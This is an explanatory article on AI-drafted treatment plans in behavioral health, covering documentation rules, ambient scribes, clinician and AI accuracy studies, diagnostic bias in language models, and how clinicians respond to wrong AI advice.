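# AI-drafted treatment plans and clinician judgment in behavioral health

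## What is a treatment plan, and how does AI come to draft it?

Behavioral health is the part of health care that deals with mental illness and substance use. Its practitioners include psychiatrists, psychologists, counselors and clinical social workers, and most of them write a treatment plan for each patient. The plan links the patient's diagnosis and problems to goals, interventions, measures of progress and review dates. In the last few years, software built on large language models (systems that generate text from patterns learned from very large amounts of writing) has begun to draft these plans, along with diagnoses and session notes. The clinician reads the draft, makes any necessary changes and signs it.

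The arrangement is based on the assumption that whoever signs the plan has also thought the case through. It is unclear whether this is still true when AI drafts the plan, and most of the relevant research comes from other branches of medicine.

### The plan and the work behind it

For a patient who has panic attacks on buses, one entry in the plan might include the problem (two attacks a week, no bus rides since March), a goal (riding to work alone by September), an intervention (weekly graded exposure, in which the patient faces the feared situation in small steps), a measure (a diary of rides and attacks) and a review in 90 days.

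Requirements in the United States vary by setting. For psychiatric hospitals, the federal rule that FindLaw reproduces requires a plan to include a substantiated diagnosis, short-term and long-range goals, the specific treatments and each team member's responsibilities. Federal guidance on that rule, quoted on the State of Indiana's *Treatment Planning* page, adds that goals need specific dates and that staff should revise the plan as the patient reaches them. For intensive outpatient programs, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a physician's diagnosis, the goals, and the type, amount, frequency and duration of services. Insurers add their own requirements, such as the objective, measurable goals with estimated timeframes in QualChoice's *Behavioral Health Treatment Documentation Requirements*.

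The treatment plan comes partway through a longer process. At intake, the clinic records who the patient is and what brings them in. The clinician then gathers evidence in an assessment. *Providing and Documenting Medically Necessary Behavioral Health Services* (Reed, Bollinger et al., 2017), a set of training slides for Washington State, lists what the state's rules required in a first assessment, including the presenting issues, current medications, brief histories of mental health, substance use and gambling, and any risk of harm to self or others. The clinician uses all this information to reach a diagnosis.

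A diagnosis names a patient's condition but doesn't explain it. The clinician explains it in a case formulation, an account of why the patient has these problems now and what keeps them going. Two people diagnosed with depression may need quite different plans if one stopped seeing friends after a divorce and the other drinks every night. The plan's goals and interventions should follow from the formulation. After each session, the clinician writes a progress note on what happened and how the patient responded, and periodically reviews the plan by comparing those notes with the goals. Telligen's *Documentation Standards* (2022), guidance for Wyoming's Medicaid program (public insurance for people on low incomes), describes the review as when the clinician restates needs and goals and establishes that the patient still needs the service.

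### Who reads it, and why the documents must agree

The patient is one of the plan's readers and, in principle, helps write it. Auditors using a checklist from the insurer Aetna Better Health look for the patient's signature beside a statement that they took part in developing the plan. The clinician uses the plan to keep treatment on course from week to week. Supervisors read it to see how a junior colleague is thinking, and a new therapist who takes over the case may have little else to rely on.

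Insurers read the treatment plan to decide whether to pay. They cover medically necessary treatment, which Reed and colleagues report Washington's contracts defined as a service reasonably calculated to prevent, diagnose, correct, cure or alleviate a condition, or to stop it from getting worse, where no equally effective and substantially cheaper course is available. An insurer cannot watch the therapy, so it infers necessity from the paperwork. The diagnosis has to justify the goals, the goals have to justify the interventions, and each progress note has to show the planned intervention taking place. Trainers call this chain the "golden thread". The insurer MHS Indiana asks for interventions "clearly linked" to the patient's goals, needs and diagnosis. Continued Medicare coverage can depend on the same chain. CMS's *Outpatient Psychiatric Care* page ties that coverage to evidence that the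 patient is improving according to the individualized plan.

Breaks in the thread can cost providers money. The Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing (2024) warns in its audit tool that faults in general documentation can lead to coaching or to recoupment, in which the state takes back what it paid. Reed and colleagues list penalties that include fines, loss of contract and criminal charges. Their examples of a broken thread are mundane: a poorly supported diagnosis, a goal such as "comply with treatment" that doesn't address an assessed need, and a progress note that describes a conversation without naming the intervention.

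The golden thread, as Reed and colleagues draw it, runs from assessment and diagnosis to plan, notes and review, with no separate step for the case formulation. A file can therefore satisfy an auditor even when the formulation, which takes the most judgment, is thin or missing. A plan and a year of notes can also agree perfectly with a wrong diagnosis, so consistency among the documents does not show that the diagnosis is right. Language models are very good at producing text that is consistent with other text, so an AI draft will tend to do well on the consistency test that payers apply.

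### From recording to signature

The usual tool is an ambient scribe, software that records a session, transcribes it and drafts the note. One therapist described the routine in *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (Kuang, Pope and Zhang, 2026), an interview study of 18 practicing clinicians in the United States. The therapist gets the client's consent, the tool records the session and generates a note from the transcript, and the therapist edits the note and puts it into the electronic health record.

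Speech recognition first turns the audio into text and labels who is speaking. The transcript keeps most of the words but little of the tone, posture or tears, and it may omit even a long silence.

A language model then condenses the transcript, which runs to several thousand words for a fifty-minute session, into a progress note of a few hundred. The model leaves out most of what the patient said, and nobody in the session chooses what it keeps.

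The summary goes into a template, a fixed set of headings such as presenting problem, symptoms, risk, diagnosis, goals and interventions. The template may come from the software company, the clinic or the insurer's checklist. The draft can easily leave out remarks that don't fit under any heading, and the model may add content to fill a heading that would otherwise be empty.

Next, the model writes the text by generating wording that is probable given the transcript, the template and its instructions. If the patient and therapist never settled on a goal, the model can still produce one typical for the diagnosis, and it will read as smoothly as a goal they spent twenty minutes discussing.

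The clinician then edits and signs the draft. Law and professional guidance govern how closely the clinician must read it before signing. The signed text becomes part of the record, and a later reader may be unable to tell which sentences the clinician wrote.

Some drafts start from much less information. Kuang and colleagues report that some therapists produced session notes from generic prompts such as "therapy note, client struggling in marriage". The model supplies the rest of such a note, except for anything the therapist adds afterwards. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* (Roca, Zangri and colleagues, 2026) describes Psypilot, a planning tool for psychologists that starts with more information, collected through questionnaires on symptoms, sleep, functioning and other areas. It searches a database of clinical guidelines and similar material for passages related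 to the case, then gives them to the language model along with the case details (retrieval-augmented generation). The model produces a draft with references, which the psychologist is encouraged to check, and the system logs relevant events so that others can trace them later. The paper presents the tool favorably but says the complete platform still needs independent evaluation in routine practice.

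One product may do four distinct jobs in a single pass: transcribing, summarizing, recommending and planning. Suppose a patient says, "I haven't slept properly since my mother moved in." Transcribing writes that sentence down. Summarizing shortens it to "reports insomnia since change in household", which leaves out the mother. Recommending adds something the patient did not say, for instance that the clinician should consider a standard treatment for insomnia. Planning commits to a course of action, such as six sessions of that treatment, a sleep diary, a target of six and a half hours a night, and a review in March. A transcription mistake can be checked against the recording, but there is nothing comparable to check a plan against, because it depends on a view of the whole case.

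In practice, summarizing and drafting overlap. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026), a review of generative AI in mental health care, counts both summaries and draft formulations as "decision support" and excludes only autonomous decisions about diagnosis or treatment. On that definition, even a complete AI-written formulation is support as long as a clinician makes the decision.

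One therapist whom Kuang and colleagues interviewed trusted his note-taking tool because he could delete the transcript from it, and said he would distrust the tool if the company removed that option. Deleting the transcript makes sense as protection for the patient, but it also removes the only thing he or anyone else could later check the note against.

### How many clinicians use these tools, and for what

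Note-writing is well established by now. Planning is less common, and harder to count.

The largest recent survey of psychiatrists is the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), with more than 2,000 respondents in the United States and Canada. Clinical notetaking was the most frequent use, at 26%, followed by administrative tasks at 16%. According to the association's press release, most psychiatrists do not use AI in their practice today, while according to its infographic on the same survey (American Psychiatric Association, 2026), 40% have not used it. Both can be true only if many psychiatrists have tried AI and stopped using it.

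The National Register's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Psychological Practice* (2025) found that 56.9% of the psychologists surveyed had used AI in their work. Of these 294 users, 39.5% used it to answer work-related questions, the most common use, and 31.6% (roughly 18% of all respondents) used it to write session or progress notes. In addition, 21.1% of users had it generate recommendations. This is the closest figure to treatment planning in any of these surveys, but it may include recommendations written at the end of testing reports. Most use was occasional, with 18.8% of users turning to AI weekly and 10.4% daily.

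Swedish figures show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students*, Vernmark and Andersson (2026) surveyed 1,077 psychologists and students. Of those who answered the question, 30.5% used generative AI at work daily or weekly, mostly to look things up and check facts. More than a third had never used it in their work. AI use is more common among physicians as a whole, with over 80% of the 1,692 respondents to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) using it professionally. All three of the 2026 surveys went out in January and February, so they don't reflect any changes since then.

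The interviews give more detail than the percentages about how clinicians use the tools. Kuang and colleagues spoke to 18 psychotherapists between January and May 2025. Four used AI for clinical documentation, three for treatment plans, and six to make homework for particular clients. One of the three who used it for treatment plans had used it most for "wording a treatment plan goal". Wording is sometimes a clerical matter, but a goal is also a decision about what the therapy is for. A therapist who accepts a well-worded goal from the software has accepted that decision too.

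The therapists drew the line at clinical reasoning. One said she relied on people, not ChatGPT, to help conceptualize her clients. But in another example, listed under brainstorming, a therapist asks for three paragraphs of case conceptualization for a client with three anxiety symptoms. Kuang and colleagues' abstract gives documentation as an example of a low-stakes task, while their results section lists "official clinical documentation" among the high-stakes ones. This inconsistency seems to fit treatment plans, which are both paperwork and clinical reasoning. The sample is small, and the authors warn that people who volunteer for such interviews may be more interested in AI than most of their peers. The study therefore shows how some therapists use these tools, but not how many do.

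The evidence on time saved is weaker than the evidence on use. Psychologists in the National Register survey who used AI estimated that they saved an average of 3.89 hours a week. The median was 2 hours, which is a better guide to the typical user because a minority with very large savings pulls the average up. These estimates cover every use of AI, including emails and presentations. For scribes in particular, Roca and colleagues give a 40–60% cut in time spent on notes, but they attribute it to preliminary industry reports and early academic studies and limit it to "certain contexts". Clinicians also save less time the more carefully they read the draft.

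### How this differs from radiology

Much of what researchers know about clinicians working with AI comes from radiology and other image-based specialties. Roca and colleagues, who are optimistic about AI in psychology, observe that AI reaches specialist level when the task is well defined, data are plentiful and outcomes are clearly measurable. They cite skin cancer classification as an example. A pathologist can check the software's classification by examining the lesion.

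Treatment planning has much less objective evidence to draw on. No laboratory test can settle most psychiatric diagnoses, so clinicians apply written criteria to what patients tell them and how patients behave, and two competent clinicians may disagree. Schuster's *AI Agents Are Coming* describes psychology as less formally specified than the games in which AI made its fastest gains, more dependent on context, and considerably harder to evaluate with stable or objective metrics.

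Therapy also differs from radiology in its evidence, which is a conversation the clinician helps to make. A scan exists before the radiologist looks at it and stays the same afterwards. If a therapist never asks about a period of unusual energy, the transcript may not mention one, and no software working from that transcript alone can fill the gap.

Unlike the interpretation of an X-ray, a treatment goal depends partly on what the patient wants. A draft can have the right diagnosis and a well-supported intervention and still be the wrong plan if the patient would rather repair a relationship with a brother than lower a symptom score. This makes it harder to define errors in a plan and to design experiments that test whether clinicians catch them.

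### Three hazards and a case

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It can cause commission errors, in which the clinician follows wrong AI advice, and omission errors, in which the clinician misses something because the AI did not flag it. Feeling in charge does not reliably prevent these errors. The therapists in the interview study trusted AI as long as they had, in the authors' phrase, a "hand on the wheel", but Kuang and colleagues caution that a clinician who believes she is in control may be receiving output that reinforces her existing assumptions.

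Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about losing skills to AI, and the concern was stronger among those in their first ten years of practice.

Documentation drift happens when the clinical record gradually moves away from what the patient said and what the clinician thought. Software could encourage something similar well before language models existed. In 2015, CMS's *Medicaid Documentation for Behavioral Health Practitioners* told clinicians to turn off auto-fill in electronic records and to watch for "cloned" notes, which look identical from one visit to the next.

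A fictional case shows how these hazards can occur together in one document. Ms. R. is 34 and comes to a community clinic after two months of low mood. She has lost interest in her work, sleeps badly and has stopped answering friends' messages. She scores 17 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire for depressive symptoms. About forty minutes into the intake session, while talking about her job, she mentions that a few times a year she has "a good patch". For four days or so she sleeps three hours a night, feels wonderful and clears a month's backlog. She offers this as proof that she isn't lazy. The therapist nods, meaning to come back to it, and then Ms. R. begins to talk about her father.

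The DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, requires an episode of hypomania, a milder form of mania, to last at least four days. Depression together with hypomania points to bipolar II disorder, which clinicians treat differently from ordinary depression. For example, prescribers are warier of giving an antidepressant on its own. Ms. R.'s remark is the most important thing she said in the session, but it doesn't establish the diagnosis. The therapist would need to ask what else changes in those four days, whether other people notice, and whether drugs or a deadline could explain it.

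The clinic's ambient scribe correctly transcribes the account of four-day spells of high mood. The summary omits it because it took up only a few sentences of a fifty-minute session and came up as a story about work, and the template has no heading for past periods of high mood. The draft the therapist receives gives a diagnosis of major depressive disorder. It aims to bring the PHQ-9 score below 10 in twelve weeks, proposes weekly cognitive behavioral therapy and a referral to discuss an antidepressant, and schedules a review at 90 days. Each part follows from the one before, so an auditor would find the golden thread intact. Later PHQ-9 scores won't reveal the omission either, because none of the nine questions covers elevated mood. The spells are still recorded in the transcript, if the clinic keeps it, and the therapist may remember them when she signs the plan.

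## How accurate are clinicians and AI systems on their own?

If a therapist simply accepts the AI's draft, how much a patient like Ms. R. could lose depends on how good the AI system and the therapist's unaided judgment (the conclusion she would reach without any AI output) are. Psychologists have studied clinicians' judgment since the 1950s, with humbling results. Research on AI systems is recent and small in scale, and most of it used models that companies have since replaced.

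### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. Grove and Meehl define both in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). The clinical method relies on human judgment, reached by thinking the case over and sometimes discussing it with colleagues. The mechanical or statistical method uses an explicit procedure, such as an equation. To predict whether a patient will return to hospital, a psychiatrist might read the file and form an impression, while an equation would add fixed points for age, earlier admissions and a symptom score.

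Meehl concluded that the statistical method led to better decisions than clinical judgment. By 1996 there were 136 studies comparing the mechanical and clinical methods, and the mechanical method had almost always done as well or better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others the two methods were close. A 2006 meta-analysis written for counseling psychologists found a similar advantage of 13% in its most stringent sample of studies, although the gap varied with the type of prediction, the setting and the amount of information available.

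These averages cover health and human behavior in general, but the advantage largely disappears in ordinary medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that such rules are rarely better than doctors' judgment. Usually either the rule or the doctors missed fewer cases of disease while the other raised fewer false alarms, probably because they set different thresholds for calling a case positive. Formulas may be more useful for forecasting what will happen to a patient than for recognizing a condition the doctor can examine.

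Meehl's result concerns formulas that get their weights from past cases with known outcomes and give the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. Developers instead train a language model to produce likely text, and its answer can change with the wording of the question. Meehl's result therefore does not by itself support accepting AI drafts, and researchers have to test whether language models share the advantage of formulas.

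### Foreseeing which patients will get worse

Lambert (2015), in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, reports that therapists estimate about 85% of their patients do well, but measured improvement is closer to two-thirds in clinical trials and one-third in routine care. In one survey he cites, 90% of therapists ranked themselves in the top quarter of their profession and none rated themselves below average.

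In a 2005 study by a team that included Lambert, 40 therapists predicted at the end of each session for three weeks whether the client would leave treatment worse off than at the start. Half were trainees, and the others averaged ten years' experience after the doctorate. All knew they were competing with a statistical method, and the researchers had reminded them that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate. The researchers then followed 550 clients to the end of treatment and compared their first and final scores on the Outcome Questionnaire-45, a five-minute self-report measure of distress and functioning.

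In the 2005 study *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, therapists predicted that three clients would deteriorate. Only one of these predictions, made by a trainee, was correct. In all, 40 clients deteriorated. According to Lambert, an algorithm using the clients' questionnaire scores identified 36 of them. The study's abstract, however, reports that the algorithm identified 100% of the clients who had deteriorated at termination, and 85% by their third session.

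The comparison somewhat favored the algorithm because it had the clients' scores on the questionnaire that the researchers used to define deterioration, and the therapists did not. Lambert is also a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire. He does not report how many false alarms the algorithm raised in this study, but his figures from later trials suggest that it raises many. The system flags 20% to 40% of clients, and about 80% of those flagged did not deteriorate even when their therapists received no warning. The algorithm's warnings are still far more useful than the therapists' forecasts, and clinics now use such scores to monitor treatment.

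The therapists' record looks much better as a percentage. They were right about 509 of 550 clients, or 92.5%, because they predicted that almost nobody would get worse and almost nobody did. Researchers use a statistic called kappa to deal with this problem. It measures how far two sets of judgments agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

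A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the therapists rarely predicted deterioration and it rarely happened, chance alone would produce 92.3% agreement, so their kappa was about 0.04.

Experience did not help in this study, and it helps little elsewhere. Spengler and colleagues (2009) pooled judgments by 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more education and experience were more accurate by only 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12). With a difference that small, a randomly chosen clinician with more experience would be more accurate than one with less about 53% of the time. A follow-up covering research from 1997 to 2010 found a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. One plausible reason is that therapists seldom find out how their judgments turned out. Lambert notes that people in any trade overrate themselves when they get no feedback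 on their performance, and that clients often hide negative reactions during sessions.

### When two clinicians see the same patient

Researchers usually can't check a diagnosis against later events, as they can a forecast, so they test whether two clinicians who see the same patient reach the same diagnosis. The largest American test was the DSM-5 field trials. As *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes, two clinicians at each of eleven academic centers independently interviewed the same patients on separate occasions, using their usual methods.

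Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed fairly well on some severe conditions. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, reports good kappas for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. It calls the reliability of major depressive disorder "questionable" and obviously a problem. The kappa for depression was 0.28, according to *Regier and Sartorius*, a Psychology Rocks teaching page that cites the 2013 report.

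Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. With a kappa of about 0.28, they would agree on roughly 70 of the 100, but the second clinician would agree with only about 15 of the first one's 30 diagnoses.

Psychiatrists disagreed about whether that was acceptable. Psychiatric News (2012) listed depression and generalized anxiety disorder among six diagnoses whose reliability the trial report described as questionable but acceptable. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, attributed part of the problem to the trial design, because the two interviews took place at different times and symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks. He also cited the trials' attention to new diagnoses that often occur alongside these two. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, had argued against lowering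 the standard. It pointed out that researchers studying children's skin lesions had called their own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor".

Kupfer's point about the design is fair, but it also applies to ordinary practice. Ms. R. might mention her "good patch" to one clinician but not the next, and two competent clinicians would then write different diagnoses. Low reliability makes AI drafts harder to study, because when a clinician changes a diagnosis after reading a draft, an observer often cannot tell whether the change was an improvement. Most researchers get around this by writing the case themselves, so they know the intended answer.

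### AI models on written cases

The clearest result in favor of AI concerns diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician gives too much weight to one striking fact, here a past trauma, and misses the patient's main problem. Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), gave the same short cases to 232 professionals and to four AI models. One case described obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and the other a substance use disorder. In some versions the patient had also been through a serious car accident or a sexual assault, always after the main symptoms began, and nothing in the text justified a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers queried the models, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3, in January 2025. Both groups chose a diagnosis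 and a treatment from lists, with these results:

| Case and trauma | Right diagnosis: professionals | Right diagnosis: AI | Right treatment: professionals | Right treatment: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCD, car accident | 64% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| OCD, sexual assault | 46% | 91% | 43% | 91% |
| Substance use, car accident | 93% | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Substance use, sexual assault | 84% | 99% | 38% | 99% |

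Llama made all of the AI errors. The other three models chose correctly every time.

The treatment figures exaggerate how much of the gap comes from trauma. In the substance use case with a car accident, only 7% of professionals chose the PTSD treatment, and another 29% chose something else the researchers had not designated as correct. Some of those choices may have been defensible. The AI percentages come from running four models many times on the same few cases, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do on other cases.

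The models also showed the bias. When Wislocki and colleagues asked them to rate the likelihood of PTSD from 1 to 7, their average ratings rose from about 1 when the case included no trauma to between 5 and 6.2 when it included a sexual assault, much like the professionals' ratings. Most models gave the right answer when asked for a single diagnosis, but when asked to rate several, the models gave considerable weight to one that the case did not support. A free-form draft that lists possible diagnoses could be more like the rating task.

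Cases with less clear symptoms are a harder test. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short cases, varying the patient's gender, race, age, income, English and place of residence while keeping the clinical text identical. In October 2025 and February 2026, they gave the cases to ten model versions from five families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models diagnosed anorexia nervosa almost every time the text plainly described it. When the researchers made the text ambiguous, the rate fell to 24%, and the patient's identity began to affect the answer.

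In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed major depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine (gender-neutral for Latino or Latina) patients. The rate for Black patients was about two and a half times the rate for White patients. The abstract describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to get this diagnosis, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The models diagnosed anorexia more often in men than in women and more often in Asian than in White patients, contrary to the stereotype of anorexia as a disease of young White women.

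McCalla and colleagues had no human comparison group, so they cannot say whether clinicians would have done better. The ambiguous cases had no single right answer, and the models could not express doubt because they were told to name only one diagnosis. But when the clinical text stays the same, a change in the patient's race is no reason to change the diagnosis. The models also disagreed with each other on the ambiguous cases, with a kappa of 0.41 overall and from 0.01 to 0.84 between individual pairs. A clinic's choice of vendor could therefore change a patient's diagnosis, much as the choice of clinician can.

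### AI models on case formulation

Formulation is closer to treatment planning than diagnosis is. In *A comparison of the quality of integrated case formulations*, Abbas, Fosker and colleagues (2026) asked 20 psychiatric trainees and other junior doctors in Leicestershire, England, to each write a formulation from the detailed history of one of three invented cases: borderline personality disorder, bipolar disorder or OCD. An application built on GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same histories and guide as the doctors. A consultant psychiatrist scored each formulation out of 36 without knowing who or what had written it, giving up to 24 points for content and up to 12 for how well it tied the material together.

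The doctors scored 8.3 points higher on average, mostly because they included more of the relevant detail. The doctors and the application did not differ significantly in how well they tied the material together, or in their overall scores on the borderline case. The doctors took an average of 52 minutes, compared with less than ten seconds for the application. The application made no factual errors and got every diagnosis right, while two of the doctors added details that were not in the history, including a medication.

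GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, which is very old for a paper published in June 2026, so the study is weak evidence of how large the gap would be now. Another weakness is that one person did all the scoring. Doctors who had been taught this style of formulation also scored 4.5 points lower than those who had not, a strange result that may reflect the small sample. The histories were complete before anyone began to write. In the bipolar case, the patient was known to have had a manic episode, which is a much easier starting point than Ms. R.'s intake.

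Yokotani, Jikihara and Koiwa (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation*, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 25 fictional cases of parenting stress drawn from Japanese blogs. One expert in family therapy wrote a formulation for each case, and a second expert rated both the human and AI formulations on 7-point scales. With a basic prompt, Claude averaged 4.56 for correctness, compared with 5.12 for the human expert. When the researchers supplied relevant findings from published meta-analyses, Claude's correctness score rose to 5.96. Its completeness score rose from 4.60 to 6.12, compared with the expert's 4.32.

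The expert still scored highest for consistency, at 6.20. According to the abstract, this was significantly better than the machine-generated formulations, but in the detailed comparisons the difference was significant for only two of the four AI versions. The expert also wrote about half as much as Claude and always used language a client could easily follow, which Claude did in 64% to 80% of cases. Longer texts tend to score higher for completeness, but a short one may serve a parent in crisis better. Because there was only one human author, the comparison may also show more about that person's style than about experts in general.

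### Decisions without a right answer

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models in this group of studies. It compares 18 physicians and 17 psychologists with seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a task taken from Polish disability boards. The participants read about a fictional person with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, rated how well the person functioned, and decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care, which can entitle a family to substantial support.

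Ratings of functioning were not significantly linked to decisions to grant care among either the experts or the models, although one would expect lower ratings to go with more decisions to grant it. The models scored higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, but models with higher scores were no more consistent. The samples were small, so a modest link could have been missed.

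Physicians and psychologists rated functioning about equally, but psychologists granted care in an average of 5.4 cases out of ten and physicians in 3.7. In interviews, most physicians defined "basic life needs" as eating, washing, dressing and moving around, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. The models mostly gave the physicians' definition and granted care about as often as physicians did. Neither definition can be checked against a correct answer. A clinic that used one of these models would in effect adopt the physicians' view of what patients need, perhaps without noticing. Wodziński and colleagues did not tell the models to take a broader view, which might have changed the result.

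### Would patients be better off if clinicians deferred?

In the OCD case that included a sexual assault, professionals chose the right diagnosis 46% of the time, and the models did so 91% of the time. A clinician who always copied the models would have roughly doubled her accuracy. People who argue for independent clinical judgment need to account for how often it is wrong. A patient whose OCD is missed could spend months in trauma therapy while the compulsions continue.

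Clinicians know things that no transcript contains, such as how the patient looked last month. None of the vignette studies could measure the effect of this knowledge, because everyone received the same finished text. But knowing more does not necessarily lead to better judgment. The therapists in the 2005 study had met their clients in person, and they still failed to predict 39 of 40 deteriorations.

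The case for deferring to a statistical rule or AI system is strongest when the task is narrow and someone can check the answer. A statistical rule based on repeated questionnaire scores is better than a therapist at spotting who is getting worse. A good language model is probably better than many clinicians at naming the main diagnosis in a clearly written case. If it is given the relevant research, it is probably also better at making sure a formulation includes everything important.

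Clinicians are better at gathering evidence, since an AI scribe that only listens cannot ask follow-up questions. They are also better placed to explain the case briefly, in words the patient will recognize. Neither clinicians nor AI systems have shown much reliability when symptoms are ambiguous, and deferring to a model could let the patient's race influence the diagnosis.

Ms. R.'s case involves both kinds of work. A current model would very likely confirm, if asked directly, that her good patches could point to bipolar disorder. But the draft came from a summary that left out the good patches, and only her therapist can ask Ms. R. for more detail.

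## Do mental health clinicians follow AI advice when it is wrong?

Ms. R.'s therapist has good reason to question the diagnosis in the draft plan, but she may sign it anyway. To measure how often clinicians accept bad advice, researchers give them recommendations, some deliberately wrong, and compare the clinicians' decisions with those they make without the advice. Very few researchers have done this in mental health. The largest experiment, on choosing an antidepressant, took place in 2019, before language models began drafting clinical notes.

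### Right and wrong advice about antidepressants

For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues recruited 220 clinicians in the United States, mostly through social media. Psychiatrists made up 195 of the group, and the typical participant had prescribed antidepressants for ten years. Each participant read 17 short descriptions of patients with depression and chose a drug for each patient. The researchers built the descriptions from five cases, changing the names and ages. Every case included an antidepressant that had already failed, a medical reason to avoid certain drugs, and a second medical detail that looked important but wasn't.

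The clinicians worked alone in five of the 17 scenarios. In the other 12 they also saw a recommended drug, which they believed came from a machine-learning model (a program that learns from past cases to make predictions). The researchers had actually chosen the recommendations themselves, eight right and four wrong. They attributed each one to a different model so that participants would not form an opinion of any one model's reliability. The screen also listed alternative drugs, with a predicted chance that the patient would stay on each one. When the top recommendation was wrong, the alternatives were still reasonable. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines favor other drugs for such patients.

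To score the clinicians' choices, five specialists in psychiatric medication, with an average of 26 years in practice, rated 24 antidepressants for each case. The best choices earned 1 point, fair ones 0.5 and the worst 0. A clinician's score on a case was the specialists' most common rating of the chosen drug.

Clinicians averaged 0.357 when they worked alone. They averaged 0.384 with correct AI advice, a gain small enough to be due to chance, and 0.299 with wrong advice, a statistically significant but modest drop of 0.16 standard deviations.

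The clinicians did not notice that their choices had become worse. Their average confidence on a 5-point scale was 3.67 when they worked alone and 3.62 when the advice was wrong. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52), so they had some sense of which advice was bad, but their scores still fell.

The unaided score of 0.357 is well below the 0.5 a clinician would have scored by picking a "fair" drug every time. But the score measures agreement with five academics, all from the northeastern United States, not whether a patient would have recovered on the drug.

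### How often the advice has to be right

Across all 12 scenarios with advice, clinicians averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored alone. The average depends on how often the advice is right:

aided score = (share of advice that is right × score with right advice) + (share that is wrong × score with wrong advice)

In this experiment two-thirds of the advice was right:

(2/3 × 0.384) + (1/3 × 0.299) = 0.256 + 0.100 = 0.356

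The small gain on eight scenarios and the larger loss on four cancel out. The same formula gives the break-even point, the share of right advice at which clinicians do as well with the system as without it. If that share is p, then:

p × 0.384 + (1 − p) × 0.299 = 0.357

p = (0.357 − 0.299) ÷ (0.384 − 0.299) = 0.058 ÷ 0.085 ≈ 0.68

On these figures, the advice must be right more than about 68% of the time to help on average. This estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the score with right advice is 0.365 to 0.403. The low end puts the break-even point at 88% and the high end at 56%, even if the other two scores are exact. The data are also consistent with right advice not helping at all, in which case the advice would have to be right every time to break even.

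The calculation also treats every point as equally important. But recommending a drug that triggers mania is a much worse mistake than recommending one that does nothing for six weeks, and a clinic whose AI system makes the worse mistake would need the system to be right much more often.

Accuracy above the break-even point would have helped these clinicians little. Even if every recommendation had been right, their expected score would have been 0.384. Jacobs and colleagues' simulated system scored 0.667 on its own, with 1 point on eight scenarios and 0 on the other four. The researchers chose that figure rather than measuring it on a real model. A clinician who copied every recommendation would have scored almost twice as high as the average participant.

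The experiment is hard to use as an argument for protecting clinicians' independence, because ignoring right advice hurt participants' scores far more than following wrong advice did. In a simplified model where a clinician either adopts the recommendation or chooses as she would have alone, she would have to adopt right advice about 4% of the time and wrong advice about 16% to produce the observed scores. It isn't clear why wrong advice would be more persuasive, and some of the difference may be noise.

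### When the advice comes with reasons

Software companies often add explanations to AI recommendations, hoping users will spot the bad ones. Jacobs and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. The placebo explanation contained only the uninformative statement that recommendations came from patients' diagnostic codes. The feature-based explanation listed four details of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation. The heuristic explanation gave prescribing rules of thumb written by two experts, such as favoring sedating drugs for patients who can't sleep.

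The last column of this table applies the break-even formula to each kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 61% |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 100% |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 | 70% |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 | 48% |

Scores were significantly lower than those of clinicians working alone only when wrong advice came with the feature-based explanation (0.262 against 0.357). The other differences could easily be due to chance. Each score with wrong advice has a margin of error of about ±0.05, so the break-even points in the table are illustrative and do not establish a ranking.

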